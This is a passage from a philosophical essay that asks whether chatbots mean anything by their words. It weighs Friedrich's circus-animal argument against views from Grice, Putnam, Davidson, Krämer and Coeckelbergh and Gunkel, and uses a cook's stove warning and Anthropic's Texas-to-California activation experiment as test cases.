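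Searle's argument, if accepted, would not show that no machine can think, because it was aimed at programs rather than machines as such. According to Thies, Searle grants that a computer with the same structure and materials as the human brain could think, and would probably even be conscious of itself. Step 1 of Friedrich's argument allows the same exception, because it does not cover a machine that worked on human principles.

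The models of 2026 fall under step 1, because they still produce text token by token in a way no person does. The comparison in step 3 fits them less well than it fitted the first ChatGPT. Rosa's exhibitor knew the trick before the mare learned it, but a company that trains a model on problems with checkable answers rewards success without knowing how the model will achieve it.

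## Meaning and the thinker's relation to the world

Friedrich's circus animal doesn't know what it is doing or what its answer "means for us". The German verb *bedeuten*, like the English "mean", can refer to what a sign stands for or to how much something matters. A horse that taps seven times doesn't know that the taps stand for a number, or why the audience gasps. Friedrich's words fit both senses, and it is unclear from the quoted sentence which he intends.

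Riethmüller credits Friedrich with showing that ChatGPT's chatter is communication without meaning, but he quotes none of the steps in the argument. The words "for us" suggest Friedrich's reasoning is that the text on the screen has meaning only because people read it.

Taken literally, Friedrich's claim is too strong. "The stove is hot" means that the stove is hot, no matter who or what produces the sentence, and a reader who took it to mean something else would be wrong. But a machine's sentences may lack another kind of meaning. In 1957 the British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what words mean from what a speaker means by them. Roughly, speakers mean something if they intend to get a belief across to their listeners and intend them to recognise this. The manufacturer of a stove has such intentions when it puts a warning label on it. With a chatbot's answer, neither the company nor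 the people who wrote the training text chose the sentence. The best version of Friedrich's claim is therefore that the chatbot's words have a meaning, but nobody means anything by them.

Friedrich's earlier writings give only hints of what a speaker needs. A chapter heading in his 2012 book plays on *begreifen*, to comprehend, and *greifen*, to reach for something with the hand, which suggests that he connected comprehension with handling things. The abstract of his article *Die Herkunft der digitalen Welt* (Friedrich, 2018) describes digital communication as mainly the delivery and processing of information, with sender and receiver regularly changing roles. A chatbot fits that description, so if he still held this view in 2023, whatever a chatbot lacks must be something other than the ability to exchange information. Neither the heading nor the abstract explains how experience, a body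 or purposes give words their meaning, and Riethmüller reports nothing about this from the AI book.

### A cook and a language model

A cook says "The stove is hot" to a trainee reaching across it. She has just felt the heat on her arm and wants him to pull back his sleeve. If he replies that he switched the stove off an hour ago, she can hold her palm over the burner to find out which of them is right.

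A language model can produce the same sentence in a short story, where there is no stove. It can also produce it for someone who writes that the stove has been on for ten minutes and asks whether to lift the pan with bare hands. The sentence is then probably true of a real stove, but the model's only link to that stove is the user's message. If the user is looking at the wrong dial, the model can't detect the mistake by itself.

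The cook has several things that the model lacks, but she doesn't need all of them to mean what she says. Some people are born unable to feel pain or heat, and they can still warn someone about a stove. She also doesn't need to have been near this stove. If a colleague had phoned to say he had left it on, she could have relayed the warning, and she would have been connected to the stove through someone else's words, as the model is.

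The American philosopher Hilary Putnam took this thought further in 1975. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), argue that a model's words may refer to things in a similar way, because the text it learned from has a history that leads back to those things. This is a good reason to doubt that "stove" is an empty sign when a model produces it. But Putnam was also trying to talk about elms, and Friedrich's supporters would question whether a model tries to talk about anything.

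The two remaining differences between the cook and the model are that she can check and that she cares whether the trainee burns himself. In the lecture *KI und das Leben des Geistes* ("AI and the Life of the Mind"), Feige (2026) discusses the complaint that AI systems "don't give a damn", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher John Haugeland.

Cameras and tools can let a model check its statements against the world. ChatGPT has accepted photographs since September 2023, and in 2025 Google DeepMind introduced models that control robots. If a model receives readings from a thermometer on a stove and can switch off the power, its statements change as the stove cools, and it can test whether the switch worked. If it also controlled a robot arm that heat could damage, it would have something to avoid.

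In 1980 Searle considered a robot with a camera and argued that it still wouldn't understand anything, because the camera's signals would reach the man in his Chinese room as more symbols he didn't understand. He added that anyone who asks for a camera has already conceded that processing symbols is not enough.

Caring is harder to give a robot. Engineers can give it the goal of preventing burns, and it may pursue that goal for hours. The goal's coming from the engineers doesn't rule out caring, since the trainee was also told to keep his colleagues safe and can still care about them. But if caring requires feeling, adding a thermometer won't produce it, and Friedrich's claim about meaning becomes a claim about consciousness, which he doesn't defend in the quoted passages.

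### Speaking about a shared world

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that contact with things matters to meaning. In his essay on Turing's test, in a passage Feige quotes, Davidson says that an object's words can have meaning only if the object is active in the world in certain ways. For someone else to understand those words, the object, the questioner and the world they share must interact.

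If you don't speak a cook's language, you can begin to work out what she means when she says the same thing each time you both approach a hot stove, because you can match her words with something that affects you both. If her words reached you only on a screen, you could learn which ones tend to go together, but not whether they were about stoves or chess. Davidson concluded that Turing's test gives the interrogator too little information to decide what the machine means, and therefore whether it thinks.

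This is a better argument for Friedrich's verdict on the first ChatGPT than the comparison with a circus animal, because it identifies something the program lacked. But it has a loophole, since Feige summarises Davidson as saying that sentences based on perception must have a causal connection with what they are about "or with representations" of it. Davidson may have been thinking of pictures, but a language model's training text is also full of representations of stoves.

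A machine could also meet Davidson's requirement. When a programmer tells an agent that a login page is broken, the agent can open the page, find the error and change the code. The programmer reloads the page and reports that it still fails on a phone, and the agent tries again. Both respond to the same page, and each can correct the other. This looks a lot like Davidson's three-way interaction, at least for web pages. But it wouldn't by itself show that the agent means anything when it writes about stoves.

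Feige also quotes the Canadian philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who sets a stricter requirement. In 2019 Smith doubted that any existing AI system "knows" the difference between its own states and the things in the world that we take those states to represent. If a system gets a reading of 20 degrees from a stove on which water is boiling and concludes that the thermometer has failed, it does distinguish in practice between the reading and the stove. This is evidence against Smith's doubt, but he could ask whether the system is committed to getting the stove right or is only making its data consistent.

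### How fitting answers could arise without meaning

If a chatbot means nothing by its words, its supporters can fairly ask why its answers are so often apt. Friedrich's quoted argument does not explain this, but the German philosopher Sybille Krämer offers an explanation. In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* (2025), she argues that chatbots are "meaning-blind" but that the form of written language lets them succeed anyway.

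Friedrich begins with sums on paper. To add two long numbers, people write them in columns and follow rules for the digits, without needing to think about quantities. People had therefore learned, long before computers, to do some intellectual work by temporarily setting meaning aside.

Krämer argues that everyday writing also has two sides. People read it as words and sentences, which they interpret. But it also consists of letters and fragments, whose patterns a machine can count and use in calculations. Writers produce these patterns without knowing it. The German word *Bank*, for example, means either a financial institution or a bench. The first meaning is more likely near "customer" and "credit", and the second near "pond" and "trees". People treat this as a difference in meaning, but the machine represents it as a difference in distance between points in a mathematical space. She adds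 that a system trained on enough texts about Europe could estimate the distance from Palermo to Berlin even if no text mentioned it.

Krämer thinks people then put the meaning back by interpreting the result, as airline passengers do when they read a departure board. This supports Friedrich's claim that meaning lies with us. But Krämer does not regard meaning-blindness as a defect, and her example of written sums counts against Friedrich's statement that the way AI works has nothing to do with human intelligence. If people calculate without attending to meaning, part of human thinking resembles what the machine does.

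Krämer's explanation doesn't fully account for the Palermo example. A system that estimates a distance nobody wrote down has combined scattered facts into something that works like a map. Krämer takes this to show how much is implicit in text, but a critic could reply that recovering what a text implies is a large part of understanding it. She shows that the process can be described as calculation with distances. But a description of the cook's nerve cells wouldn't mention meaning either, and we don't conclude from this that the cook means nothing.

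Krämer also relies on the premise that chatbots have access only to text, and she limits this claim to "the current stage". The premise is fairly accurate for a program that only continues text, but not for one that reads a thermometer.

### Real and apparent meaning

Both sides of the dispute have so far assumed that a chatbot either means something or only appears to. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, reject that contrast. They trace it from Plato's cave, where prisoners mistake shadows for real things, to Searle's room, where someone produces correct Chinese without understanding it. They argue that people who think chatbots are conscious accept the same contrast and only put the chatbot on the other side of it.

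Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that no speaker was ever the sole source of meaning. The cook didn't invent the word "stove", and the language she learned shapes what she notices and can say. Writing tools have also long influenced what people write. They therefore describe people, language and technology as co-authors of meaning, which arises as people use language and technology. On their view, when a user reads a chatbot's warning and picks up a cloth, the meaning lies in that exchange, and there is no further fact about whether the chatbot "really" meant it.

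This seriously challenges the idea that readers supply all the meaning, because readers don't fully control language either. But Krämer objects that people don't live in a world made only of text, since they have bodies that need food and can be harmed, and they deal with other bodies. She also suspects that Gunkel's approach makes chatbots seem too much like us by treating them as examples of what human language has always been.

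The stove example supports her. Anyone about to touch the stove has reason to care whether a warning comes from something that is keeping track of it, and we can find out by turning the stove off and seeing whether the warnings stop. The difference between a warning that tracks the stove and one that doesn't therefore doesn't depend on a hidden inner reality. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that a critic shouldn't simply appeal to "real" meaning, but Friedrich could avoid this by specifying which relation to the world a chatbot lacks.

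### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers can also look inside a model for something that corresponds to a concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The word "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model had nevertheless used something corresponding to Texas as an intermediate step.

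The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret, so the team trained a second network to imitate much of the model's calculation. Each unit in the second network tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which, together with units for capitals, made "Austin" more likely. The Dallas units also had a more direct connection to Austin.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the activity in the original model that corresponded to Texas and added activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Activity for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and activity for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though some of the replacements that weren't American states had to be added more strongly. The team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the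 prompts they tried.

The experiment shows that the model used an intermediate step rather than relying only on a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin". People might use the same step, and it worked the same way when the researchers changed the state. At this level of description, Friedrich's "other principles" look less different from ours than he suggests.

But the researchers called the units "Texas" because they respond to text about Texas. Krämer could accept every result and still say that the team had moved a point in a space of word relations. Davidson would want to know what connects the units with the place itself. A car's navigation system shows why the experiment can't settle the question. If you change the address stored under "home", the system will direct you to a different street. The stored address stands for a real place, yet hardly anyone believes that the device means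 anything by "home".

A language model can do far more with "Texas" than the device can with "home". It can generate an explanation of how Austin became the capital, or a question about whether you mean the Dallas in Texas or the one in Georgia. For a functionalist, enough such abilities would amount to understanding.
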